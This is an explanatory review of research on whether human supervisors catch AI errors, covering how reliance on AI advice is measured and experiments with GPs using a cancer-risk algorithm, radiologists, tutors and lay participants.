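# Does human supervision catch AI errors? The evidence on how AI recommendations sway the people who check them

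## What does a human supervisor do, and how is an AI's influence on that person measured?

Human supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can review, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Laws and policy papers mostly use the term "human oversight". Organisations that use it usually expect the supervisor to catch the system's mistakes. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested that expectation in experiments, most of which have a person make a decision after receiving advice from an AI.

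A family doctor deciding whether to send a patient for urgent cancer tests is a simple case. In the summer of 2020, 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England read descriptions of 20 invented patients whose symptoms might point to bowel cancer (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*). For each patient, the doctor estimated how many of 100 such people would have the cancer, gave a range around that estimate, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to refer the patient to a specialist. The doctor then saw the same patient again with a risk score from an algorithm and answered the same questions. Doctors who wanted to keep their first answers had to type them again, so that nobody would keep them out of laziness.

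The case raises the questions of whether the score influences the doctor and whether the doctor notices when the score is wrong. Kostopoulou and her colleagues set out to answer only the first. They counted a referral decision as appropriate if it fitted the national threshold, a cancer risk of 3% or more. They took each patient's risk from the algorithm itself, so its score was treated as correct for every patient. This is a fair way to test whether doctors use an established tool, but it doesn't show what they would do with a wrong score. A large shift towards the algorithm's advice may reflect good sense or gullibility, depending on whether the advice is right.

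### Approving each case, or watching and stepping in

Some supervisors must decide on every case before the AI's output takes effect, like the doctor above or a bank clerk who signs off each loan that a model has scored. This is usually called having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for any active part people take in a system's operation, including labelling its data. Other supervisors watch a system that acts by itself and intervene if something looks wrong.

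An inattentive supervisor may approve the system's actions without checking them if it needs approval, or miss an error until it is too late if the job is only to monitor. AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little direction, can require both kinds of supervision. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, and who also receive plans, tool choices and intermediate results faster than they can review them. Experimenters have mostly studied people who decide case by case, which is also easier to score because each case yields one recommendation and one decision.

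### Four possible outcomes

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information, including one's own judgement. Anchoring is the related tendency to agree more readily with an answer seen before forming one's own. Overreliance and underreliance describe individual decisions rather than tendencies. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. An override is any decision that differs from the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right.

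| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right decision | Underreliance: a needless override |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance: the error goes through | The supervisor has caught the error |

The bottom row gives the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the supervisor overrides. The top row gives the false override rate, the share of its right recommendations that the supervisor overrides. Neither rate is much use alone, since a supervisor who overrides everything catches every error. The number of wrong final decisions depends on both rates and on how often the AI errs. A supervisor can also catch an error without correcting it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people used an AI tool to choose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever. A participant in such a task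 could rightly reject "dengue" but then choose a cold when the patient has influenza.

A score that pools cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong can hide how often people catch its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A person who always follows it acts "appropriately" 90% of the time but catches no errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two kinds of case separately. Adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised the pooled score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance, so the higher pooled scores don't show that explanations helped people find errors.

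Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these counts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives the usual distinction between trust, which is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. A clerk who distrusts a system may still have to use it.

### Why agreement is not influence

A competent radiologist and an AI will often agree about an X-ray even if she hasn't seen its answer. Suppose a radiologist working alone would give the same answer as the AI on 85 of 100 images, and agrees with it on 90 when she can see its answers. Her agreement rate is 90%, but if she never abandoned an answer they shared, the AI changed her mind on only 5 images, a third of the 15 on which they would have differed.

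For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that the person's decision matches the AI's, given that the person's own answer would have been different. Reliance is undefined when the person would have given the same answer as the AI.

Agreement with an AI is most misleading when one answer is far more common than the other. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Only about 7% of those 1,320 possible findings were present. A radiologist who answered "absent" every time, without looking at the X-rays or the AI's output, would have been right about 93% of the time and would have agreed with any accurate AI about as often.

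An AI can also make people more confident in an answer without changing it, an effect that measures of agreement don't capture. In the cancer experiment, GPs gave narrower ranges, on average, after seeing the algorithm's score, and they narrowed them more the closer the score was to their own estimate.

### Two experimental designs

To distinguish influence from coincidental agreement, a researcher has to know what people would have decided without the AI. One way is to have participants answer, see the advice, and answer again, as the GPs did. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and it has become the standard method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Comparing each person's answers before and after the advice shows who changed their answers, on which cases, and whether the changes brought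 them closer to the truth.

Comparing people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice has weaknesses too. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice. This probably had little effect on the GP data, because second thoughts unrelated to the advice should go in both directions, and only 9 of 3,140 responses moved away from the algorithm's score. Repeated use of an AI may also influence the first answers people give in later cases, so those answers are not fully independent of it. The GPs' first estimates drifted towards the algorithm over the 20 patients, and von Felten and colleagues added the order of trials to their analysis after they realised that something similar could happen in their experiment.

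The more serious problem is that writing down an answer first may itself make the advice less influential. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by showing some veterinary radiologists the AI's findings together with the X-ray and having the others record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI's differed. People may dislike reopening finished work, or may defend what they have already put on record. The order made very little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life. The sample was small, all the participants worked for one company, and the correct answers came from a majority vote of experts who often disagreed.

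*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) cites another experiment in which answering before seeing the AI's advice improved accuracy, and others in which overall performance stayed the same. Answer-first experiments therefore probably understate somewhat the influence of advice shown from the start, though it is unclear by how much.

The alternative is to use a control group. The researcher randomly assigns people to see the case with or without the advice, and compares their answers. Nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so this is the better test of a tool that will show its output at once. Suppose that 20 of 100 unaided doctors give a certain wrong diagnosis, and that 35 of 100 give it when the AI recommends it. All 35 followed wrong advice and count as cases of overreliance, but the AI caused only about 15 of the errors, since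 about 20 of the doctors would have made the mistake anyway.

A control group cannot show which people the advice influenced, because the comparison measures influence only as a difference between averages. If the advice pushes some people towards an answer and others away from it, the two effects cancel out. Differences between the people in the two groups also add noise, so the experiment needs more participants. An experiment with no control group and no answers recorded before the advice can still measure a catch rate, but not what the advice changed.

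### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the answer-first design allows a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 10%, the algorithm gives 30%, and the doctor's final answer is 25%. The doctor has moved 15 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it in full. The value is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they moved beyond it.

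The fraction is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a doctor who goes from 29% to 32% on advice of 30% scores 3. Researchers therefore limit extreme values, but they use different limits, so averages from different studies may not be comparable. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), which analysed the GPs' estimates, restricted the measure to between 0 and 1. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) allowed values from −5 to 5.

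An average can also be unlike most of the responses behind it. The GPs' mean weight of advice was 0.54, but in only 12% of responses was the final estimate about midway between the doctor's first estimate and the algorithm's. In 29.0% the doctor didn't change the estimate at all, and in 27.2% the doctor adopted the algorithm's figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues saw a similar pattern among crowdworkers, and proposed that people first decide whether to use advice at all, then how far to follow it.

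A shift in an estimate also doesn't have to change what anyone does. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that the same GPs changed their stated inclination to refer 26% of the time but changed their decision only 3% of the time. The doctor in the example above went from 10% to 25%, both far above the 3% threshold for referral. More importantly, the weight of advice doesn't measure accuracy. It would be 0.75 whether the patient's true risk was 30% or 2%.

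### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a refinement that uses only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice and one of the two is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Both are proportions that would ideally equal 1. Relative self-reliance is a narrow kind of catch rate, because it leaves out every case in which the person would have erred without the AI.

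Researchers count overreliance in different ways. When a person and an AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the older method counts the case as overreliance and the newer one excludes it. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used the older method, ten used the newer one, and two used a third. A rate of overreliance therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases it includes.

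Guo and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that the usual definition relies on hindsight. If an AI is right nine times in ten and nothing distinguishes the tenth case, following it every time is sensible, and the one bad result doesn't show poor judgement. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's, and knows how reliable each is in cases of that kind. A person's shortfall against this ideal has two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

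Suppose, using invented figures, that a person alone scores 70 points, the AI alone 80, and the ideal decision-maker 90. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as this person does would score 88, and the person with the AI scores 78. Of the 12 points lost, 2 come from the overall rate of following and 10 from poor discrimination between good and bad advice, so urging this person to be more sceptical would do little good. Signal detection theory, an older statistical method, similarly separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, with 200 GPs who could revise their answers after seeing an algorithm's estimate.

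The person in the example does better with the AI than without it (78 against 70) but worse than the AI alone (80). A combined score above 80, the better of the two separate scores, would show human-AI synergy, which many researchers call complementarity. Steyvers and Kumar point out that people can improve on their unaided performance simply by always following a more accurate AI, so such an improvement isn't evidence that anyone caught an error. They also caution that experiments with simulated AI, in which the researcher sets the error rate in advance, may not reflect how real systems behave, because real systems' answers are somewhat correlated with people's. If a real system tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, its errors will be harder to catch than those an experimenter plants.

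## What did the Connect Four and cancer-referral experiments find?

Two experiments with the answer-first design, one on Connect Four and the other on the English GPs' cancer referrals, indicate how far an AI's advice moves people and whether it improves their decisions. Good advice helped in both, but people missed a good deal of the possible improvement.

### Connect Four with strong and weak advisers

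In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. For *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024) had people play ten games with a neural network as their adviser. In each round, the player proposed a move, saw the network's recommendation, and then made the final move. The researchers varied how much training the network had received (low, medium or high) and whether its advice was categorical or probabilistic. Each player played with only one of the six combinations.

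Players with the highly trained network improved but soon levelled off, and Dunning and colleagues attribute this plateau to uncritical reliance on the network. A player who copies every recommendation plays as well as the network from the first game but cannot become better than it by copying. Copying also gives little practice in working out why a move is good. The researchers concluded that the networks' value depended partly on whether users could learn from the advice.

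Players advised by the less skilled networks relied on them too little. A weak network can still help a player who knows when to follow its advice, because it will sometimes find a move the player has missed. Ortner observed a similar pattern in rock-paper-scissors, where players often underused an algorithm's recommendations, particularly after it had made early errors.

Both results would make sense if players formed one opinion of the adviser and applied it to every move. They would then accept a strong network's occasional blunders and reject a weak network's good suggestions. Players who could tell good recommendations from bad ones would avoid both mistakes, but that takes some skill at the game, which people who need advice usually lack.

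The format of the advice had no effect on the players' skill or their choices. This is mildly surprising, since probabilities could show a player when the network's advice is uncertain. One experiment on one simple game can't show whether displaying an AI's uncertainty helps people in other tasks.

### How the cancer score changed referrals

The GPs in the experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues also had a strong adviser, QCancer, a statistical risk calculator from the early 2010s that some practices already had in their records software. The researchers didn't tell the doctors its name. Its estimates of bowel cancer risk for the 20 invented patients ranged from 0.6% to 57%.

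After seeing the scores, the doctors made decisions that fitted the national 3% threshold 68% of the time, up from 63% before. The odds of such a decision were 1.45 times as high. These percentages count every "uncertain" answer as not fitting the threshold. Without the cases in which a doctor was uncertain before or after seeing the score, the rise is smaller, from 75.2% to 77.5%.

We can work out where the improvement came from using the paper's published totals. In the table below, a decision fits the threshold if the doctor was likely to refer a patient with a score of 3% or more, or unlikely to refer a patient with a lower score.

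| Decision before the score | Fits afterwards | Uncertain afterwards | Conflicts afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits the threshold** | 1,907 | 57 | 18 | 1,982 |
| **Uncertain** | 163 | 219 | 36 | 418 |
| **Conflicts with the threshold** | 77 | 105 | 558 | 740 |

Before seeing the score, the doctors made 740 firm decisions that conflicted with the threshold. After seeing it, they kept 558 of these (about three quarters) and fully reversed only 77 (about 10%). They also reversed 18 of the 1,982 firm decisions that already fitted the threshold (about 1%). Most of the improvement came from doctors who had been undecided. The number of appropriate decisions rose by 165 overall, with a net 59 from reversals and 106 from moves out of "uncertain", minus moves into it.

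A reversal rate of 10% looks low compared with some laboratory results. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people made a visual judgement, received advice from another person or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. They reversed 29.5% of the choices the adviser disagreed with, and did so more often when their first choice had been wrong. But the adviser gave a specific answer, so people could easily see when it differed from their own. The GPs saw only a number and had to decide whether it justified a referral.

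Many of the GPs may not have known that the threshold for referral was 3%. The researchers didn't mention it, and only four of the 94 GPs who left comments at the end brought it up. A doctor who saw a score of 4% and still thought referral unlikely may have believed the score but considered 4% a low risk. The 558 unchanged decisions therefore can't all count as rejections of the algorithm's advice.

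### How far the estimates moved

The doctors' risk estimates changed much more than their decisions did. Where doctors became less inclined to refer, their average estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6%, and the algorithm's average score was 3.5%. They moved 15.0 of the 19.1 points toward the algorithm's score, which gives a weight of advice of about 0.79. Where they became more inclined to refer, their average estimate rose from 12.4% to 27.5%, and the algorithm's average score was 31.2%. This was a move of 15.1 of the 18.8 points, a weight of about 0.80.

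These two figures are calculated from group averages, and they cover only the 808 responses in which the doctor's inclination to refer changed. Those responses will seldom include doctors who ignored the score. A ratio of averages also gives large gaps more weight than small ones. Across all 3,140 responses, doctors moved an average of 10.2 points and the average gap was 16.5, a ratio of 0.62, but the mean of the individual weights was 0.54. The 0.8 figure therefore describes cases in which the inclination to refer changed, and would overstate the algorithm's usual influence.

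Pálfi and colleagues call the weight of 0.54 one of the highest in the research on advice. One early set of experiments with advice from other people mostly found weights between 0.2 and 0.3, and a later series with advice from algorithms found 0.35 to 0.45. Pálfi and colleagues still consider 0.54 too low, because they think an algorithm as accurate as QCancer should get a weight close to 1.

The experiment's design could have raised or lowered the figure. The GPs knew the study was about algorithms, so those who volunteered may have liked algorithms more than most doctors do. Some may have moved towards the score because they expected the researchers to compare their answers with it. But having to write down a first estimate probably made them move less. Doctors may also be influenced by where advice comes from. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death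 in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice from another clinician.

### High scores and low scores

The odds that a doctor's inclination to refer would change were about three times as high when the score was above the doctor's own estimate as when it was below. The paper's text and one of its tables disagree on how many changes were towards referral and how many were away from it, so those counts can't be used here. Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute the difference to caution, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary appointment. One GP wrote that a low score "doesn't really influence if I change my answers but a high likelihood does".

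Caution may not be the whole explanation. The doctors overestimated the risk in 70% of their responses, and many of the lower scores they saw were still well above the 3% threshold for referral. A score of 20% gave a doctor who had guessed 2% a good reason to start referring, but it gave a doctor who had guessed 40% no reason to stop. The researchers didn't model whether the score and the doctor's estimate were on opposite sides of the threshold, so their results can't separate caution from sensible use of the score.

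Overall, the GPs still seemed reluctant to withhold referrals. Twelve of the 20 patients had scores above 3%, so doctors who applied the threshold strictly would have referred 60% of the patients. The GPs leaned towards referral in 69% of responses before seeing the scores and in 68% afterwards. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, which concerns oesophageal cancer, cites this reluctance in arguing that a risk tool won't necessarily change doctors' behaviour.

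If GPs treated wrong scores in the same way, they would prevent more of the errors from scores that were much too low than from scores that were much too high. A worried doctor would often refer the patient despite the low score, but a high score would more easily lead to an unnecessary referral. This is a guess based on how GPs treated scores that the study assumed were right.

### Information about the algorithm, and practice with it

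Before they began, half of the GPs read that the algorithm was built from the records of 2.5 million patients and that, in a validation study, it had told patients with cancer from patients without it about 90% of the time. Of these 80 doctors, 72 said they would trust its estimates. At the end, the 80 doctors had a slightly better opinion of the algorithm than the others did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but the two groups' referral decisions did not detectably differ.

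Their risk estimates didn't clearly differ either. In the main analysis by Pálfi and colleagues, the evidence slightly favoured no effect, while a simpler, unplanned analysis weakly favoured an effect, so a small one remains possible. The doctors mostly thought well of cancer risk calculators already, so the description may have made little difference. Still, an unnamed algorithm with no stated record changed their estimates about as much as one with good credentials. They may have reasonably assumed that medical researchers wouldn't show them a bad algorithm.

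The doctors' first estimates moved only slightly towards the algorithm's. The average gap was 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second, at least a day later. Several GPs wrote that they had learned how much particular symptoms add to a patient's risk, and Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that doctors could train with such algorithms.

The evidence that doctors learned from QCancer is reasonable, but the study counted any movement towards its scores as an improvement. Doctors who learned a faulty algorithm's errors would also move closer to its scores. The experiment also had no group that assessed the same patients without seeing scores, so practice at estimating risk numerically may explain part of the change.

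### When doctor and algorithm are far apart

When an AI is badly wrong, its advice will often differ sharply from a competent person's opinion. People would therefore be more likely to catch these errors if they became more suspicious of advice the further it was from their own opinion.

According to the theory of egocentric discounting, people cling to their own view, so they move a fair way towards advice that differs moderately from it but much less towards advice that seems extreme. Under a rival theory, a larger gap between the advice and a person's own view acts as a stronger stimulus. People keep moving further as the gap grows, although each extra point of distance adds a little less movement than the one before.

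Pálfi and colleagues found that the GPs' estimates matched the second account. On their fitted curve, one extra point of distance moved the GPs about 0.74 of a point further when the gap was 10 points, and about 0.58 when it was 50. Within the range of the data, a larger gap never led doctors to move less. However, in an earlier study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, 15 GPs used a cancer risk tool in consultations with actors, and the experienced ones claimed to ignore the tool when it conflicted with their own judgement.

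Doctors who gave a narrow range around their first estimate, indicating confidence, changed that estimate less than those who gave a wide one. After doctors saw the algorithm's score, the average range shrank from 18.5 points to 16.0. They narrowed their range in 41% of responses and widened it in 17%.

According to a model that the researchers fitted afterwards, doctors gained some confidence on average unless the disagreement exceeded 56 points, even though a large disagreement means that somebody is badly mistaken. Very large gaps are uncommon in the data, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

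By the study's standard, doctors were right to move a long way when the gap was large, because a large gap always meant that they had misjudged the risk. But a large error in the algorithm would also produce a large gap. If doctors responded to it in the same way, they would move a long way toward a wrong estimate, and patients would not be protected from even large errors. We can't tell from this study whether doctors would do so, because its algorithm was accurate.

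### Why a doctor may accept the score and still refer

The 2025 experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues helps explain why doctors change their referral decisions less than their risk estimates. Its 200 GPs, none of whom had taken part in the first study, each assessed nine invented patients. This time the doctors first said how likely they were to refer the patient, then placed the patient's risk in one of four categories, from negligible to high. After seeing QCancer's score, they could revise both answers.

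The results resembled the earlier ones. Doctors changed their referral answer in 25% of cases and their risk category in 35%. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, and again most of the gain came from doctors who stopped being uncertain. Excluding uncertain answers, the share rose from 84.6% to 86.5%. That smaller increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, although a second kind of analysis favoured a real improvement.

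After the last patient, the researchers asked the GPs what they thought referrals do for patients, for the health service and society, and for doctors and their practices. GPs who saw larger benefits for patients were more likely to refer, even after the researchers accounted for how risky each doctor considered the case. Perceived benefits and harms to the health service also predicted referral, though less strongly. The doctors' own interests had no detectable effect, but the patients were invented, so the doctors faced none of the pressure that a real practice might put on them.

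The GPs also said how many patients without cancer they would be willing to refer in order to find one with it. The median answer was 33. A group of patients exactly at the 3% threshold would contain about 32 people without cancer for each person with it, so the typical doctor's preference was close to official policy. But the answers varied widely, and 34 of the 200 doctors would accept 90 or more.

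Seeing the score lowered the doctors' estimates of the risk but did not detectably weaken the link between their values and their referrals. A doctor can believe that a patient has a 2% risk of cancer and still refer, because she thinks that risk justifies a hospital appointment.

The doctor who makes that referral disagrees with the policy that turns the score into a decision, but she hasn't found anything wrong with the score itself. Anyone who treated the 3% threshold as the AI's recommendation would still count her referral as an override, and might take it as a sign that she was supervising the AI vigilantly. The same behaviour would lead her to refer some patients whose risk the algorithm had underestimated, but she would do so without having noticed the error.

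The link between the GPs' values and their referrals is a correlation. The GPs rated the harms and benefits after making their decisions, so some may have adjusted their stated values to match. QCancer gives a probability rather than a recommendation, and the researchers suspect that explicit advice to refer or not would put more pressure on doctors to conform.

### Neither experiment counts the errors people catch

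Kostopoulou and colleagues treated every QCancer score as correct, so the doctors had no AI error to catch. Doctors who followed a worse algorithm would also have appeared to improve if the researchers had scored their decisions against it.

The written cases also left out much of what might help a doctor notice a bad score. Apart from some scene-setting, they contained only the symptoms and risk factors that QCancer uses. In a surgery, a GP may see that the patient looks ill, remember last year's visit, or order another test. Such knowledge is a large part of the reason for having a doctor check the algorithm. And because the patients were invented, there was no diagnosis to show whether a doctor who disagreed with QCancer was right.

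Connect Four suits the question better in one respect, because every position has an objectively best move and a poorly trained network will recommend some bad ones. But Dunning and colleagues compared how well people played with networks of different skill, which doesn't show how often players caught bad recommendations. A player can reject a bad recommendation and then make another bad move, or follow a bad recommendation and still win. Uncritical reliance on a skilled network suggests that players accepted its few bad moves, but doesn't show how many. Too little reliance on a weak network doesn't mean that players were good at spotting its mistakes either, since they may have been rejecting its good moves just as often.

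## How often do people follow an AI recommendation that is wrong?

Researchers can measure how often people catch an AI's errors by showing them advice the researchers know is wrong. Some researchers invent the errors, and others pick cases that a real system got wrong. People in these experiments usually did much worse when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Only experiments that also measured how people did on the same cases without the advice can show how much of that difference the wrong advice caused.

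### Right advice compared with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, which indicate how suspicious an image looks. Sánchez (2026) describes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

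Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the images when the AI's suggestion was right, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The wrong suggestions probably caused only part of these drops. No radiologist rated the images without a suggestion, so the experiment can only compare wrong advice with right advice. The right suggestions presumably corrected some mistakes, and the radiologists would have misrated some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions anyway. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% of the images correctly (an invented figure), then right suggestions would have raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, so the 60-point drop would overstate the harm by half. The 12 images may also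 have been harder than the rest.

The results also don't show exactly how often the radiologists followed a wrong suggestion, since some may have rejected it and picked another wrong category. The inexperienced group therefore followed at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions, and the very experienced group at most about 55%. The wrong suggestions must still have lowered accuracy a lot. The inexperienced group was right about four in five images when the suggestion was correct but only one in five of these 12, and they would be unlikely to do that badly with no suggestion.

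Experiments with chatbots have the same problem. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases for one group, and left the other group's suggestions unaltered. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. But neither group worked without AI, and the comparison group presumably had good advice on those three cases. The difference between the groups therefore includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice.

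*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) compares physicians' answers before and after they saw a chatbot's output. When the output was biased, their second answers were often no better than their first. The estimated odds ratio for this outcome was about 46, but its confidence interval ran from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The measure also combines physicians whose answers got worse with those whose answers stayed the same, even though a physician who keeps a right answer despite bad advice is supervising well. Many of the physicians seem to have had doubts, since they were much more likely to rate the biased responses poorly.

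A newer randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), also found signs of overreliance among physicians using an assistant that made suggestions while they were still questioning the patient.

### The AI's errors with and without its advice

Other researchers measured how well people did without AI on the cases that the AI got wrong. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The researchers separately analysed the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. A reader may take an unmarked image as a sign that there is no cancer, even though the AI has given no explicit recommendation.

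In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each looked at three X-ray examinations of arms and hands from a set of 21. They answered first, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was a real system that had done well in the laboratory but was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations.

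In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. After some training, they assessed 20 pieces of praise without AI and 20 with a label from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Four of the 20 labels were wrong, but none of the first five.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on 122 questions that it had little confidence in answering. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception by another AI, and the model got 76 of them wrong. Lay participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, while others answered without seeing these.

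The table shows how often people were right on the cases that the AI got wrong.

| People and task | Right without AI | Right with AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening readers, missed cancers (reviewed by Sánchez) | 71% | 39% | −32 |
| Lay participants, tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | 46.4% | 24.5% | −21.9 |
| Trained tutors, tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | 48.4% | 34.0% | −14.4 |
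| Student radiographers, X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers, X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |
| Lay participants, hard questions (Xu and colleagues) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |

Wrong advice usually made people less accurate, but the largest fall in the other studies was only about half the 60-point drop among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists. In the tutoring study, lay participants followed 75.5% of GPT-4's wrong labels and tutors followed 66.0%, but both groups gave the same wrong answers slightly more than half the time when they saw no label. The follow rates alone therefore overstate how much the labels swayed people. GPT-4 evidently tended to fail on cases that people also found hard, as Steyvers and Kumar warned that real systems might.

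Accuracy fell least among the radiographers when the AI was wrong. Across students and qualified radiographers, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, but only the rise was statistically significant. Having to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation may have protected them, and the AI's poor performance may have too. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust in the AI fell over the study from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers.

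However, Rainey and colleagues may have underestimated the harm. Their first figure is based on answers about single images, and their last on answers about whole examinations, which contain two or more images. A fracture can be visible from one angle and not from another, so people would probably have improved a little after seeing every image, even without AI. This improvement would hide some of the harm from wrong advice.

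In the study by Xu and colleagues, participants adopted one of GPT-5-mini's suggestions 61.0% of the time on questions the model got wrong, yet they were no less accurate than people who hadn't seen the suggestions. People without the suggestions were right only about one time in five, so a bad suggestion would often have replaced one wrong answer with another. The model's second suggestion was also sometimes right, so participants who adopted a suggestion were still right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions.

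The suggestions did mislead people on some questions. The 122 questions came from a wider set of 191. On 15 of those 191, both suggestions were wrong and most people who had them answered wrongly, while most people without them answered correctly. On another 18, both suggestions were wrong but most people still answered correctly. The comparison is imperfect because participants in every group could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

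The unchanged accuracy should give little reassurance to an organisation that wants its reviewers to catch errors. The participants did little harm by following the suggestions, but they let most of the model's errors through.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether a recommendation is right can ask for more information or pass the case to somebody else, but must first recognise and admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI makes people less willing to admit this.

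In five experiments, 3,132 online participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave the answer blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose the questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that gave the advice, got them wrong almost every time.

In the first two experiments, participants with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it on each question. They declined to answer 6% of the questions in one experiment and 3% in the other, compared with 36% and 44% among participants without access.

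In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table gives the average results, with the share of wrong answers worked out by subtraction.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
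| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With no money at stake, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points came from questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 20 from questions they would have answered correctly. People also became more confident with access to the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

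Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That argument relies on hindsight, because participants couldn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail. Guo and colleagues' objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance would suggest the same criticism. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe this one, and three stronger models the researchers tried often got the easier questions right.

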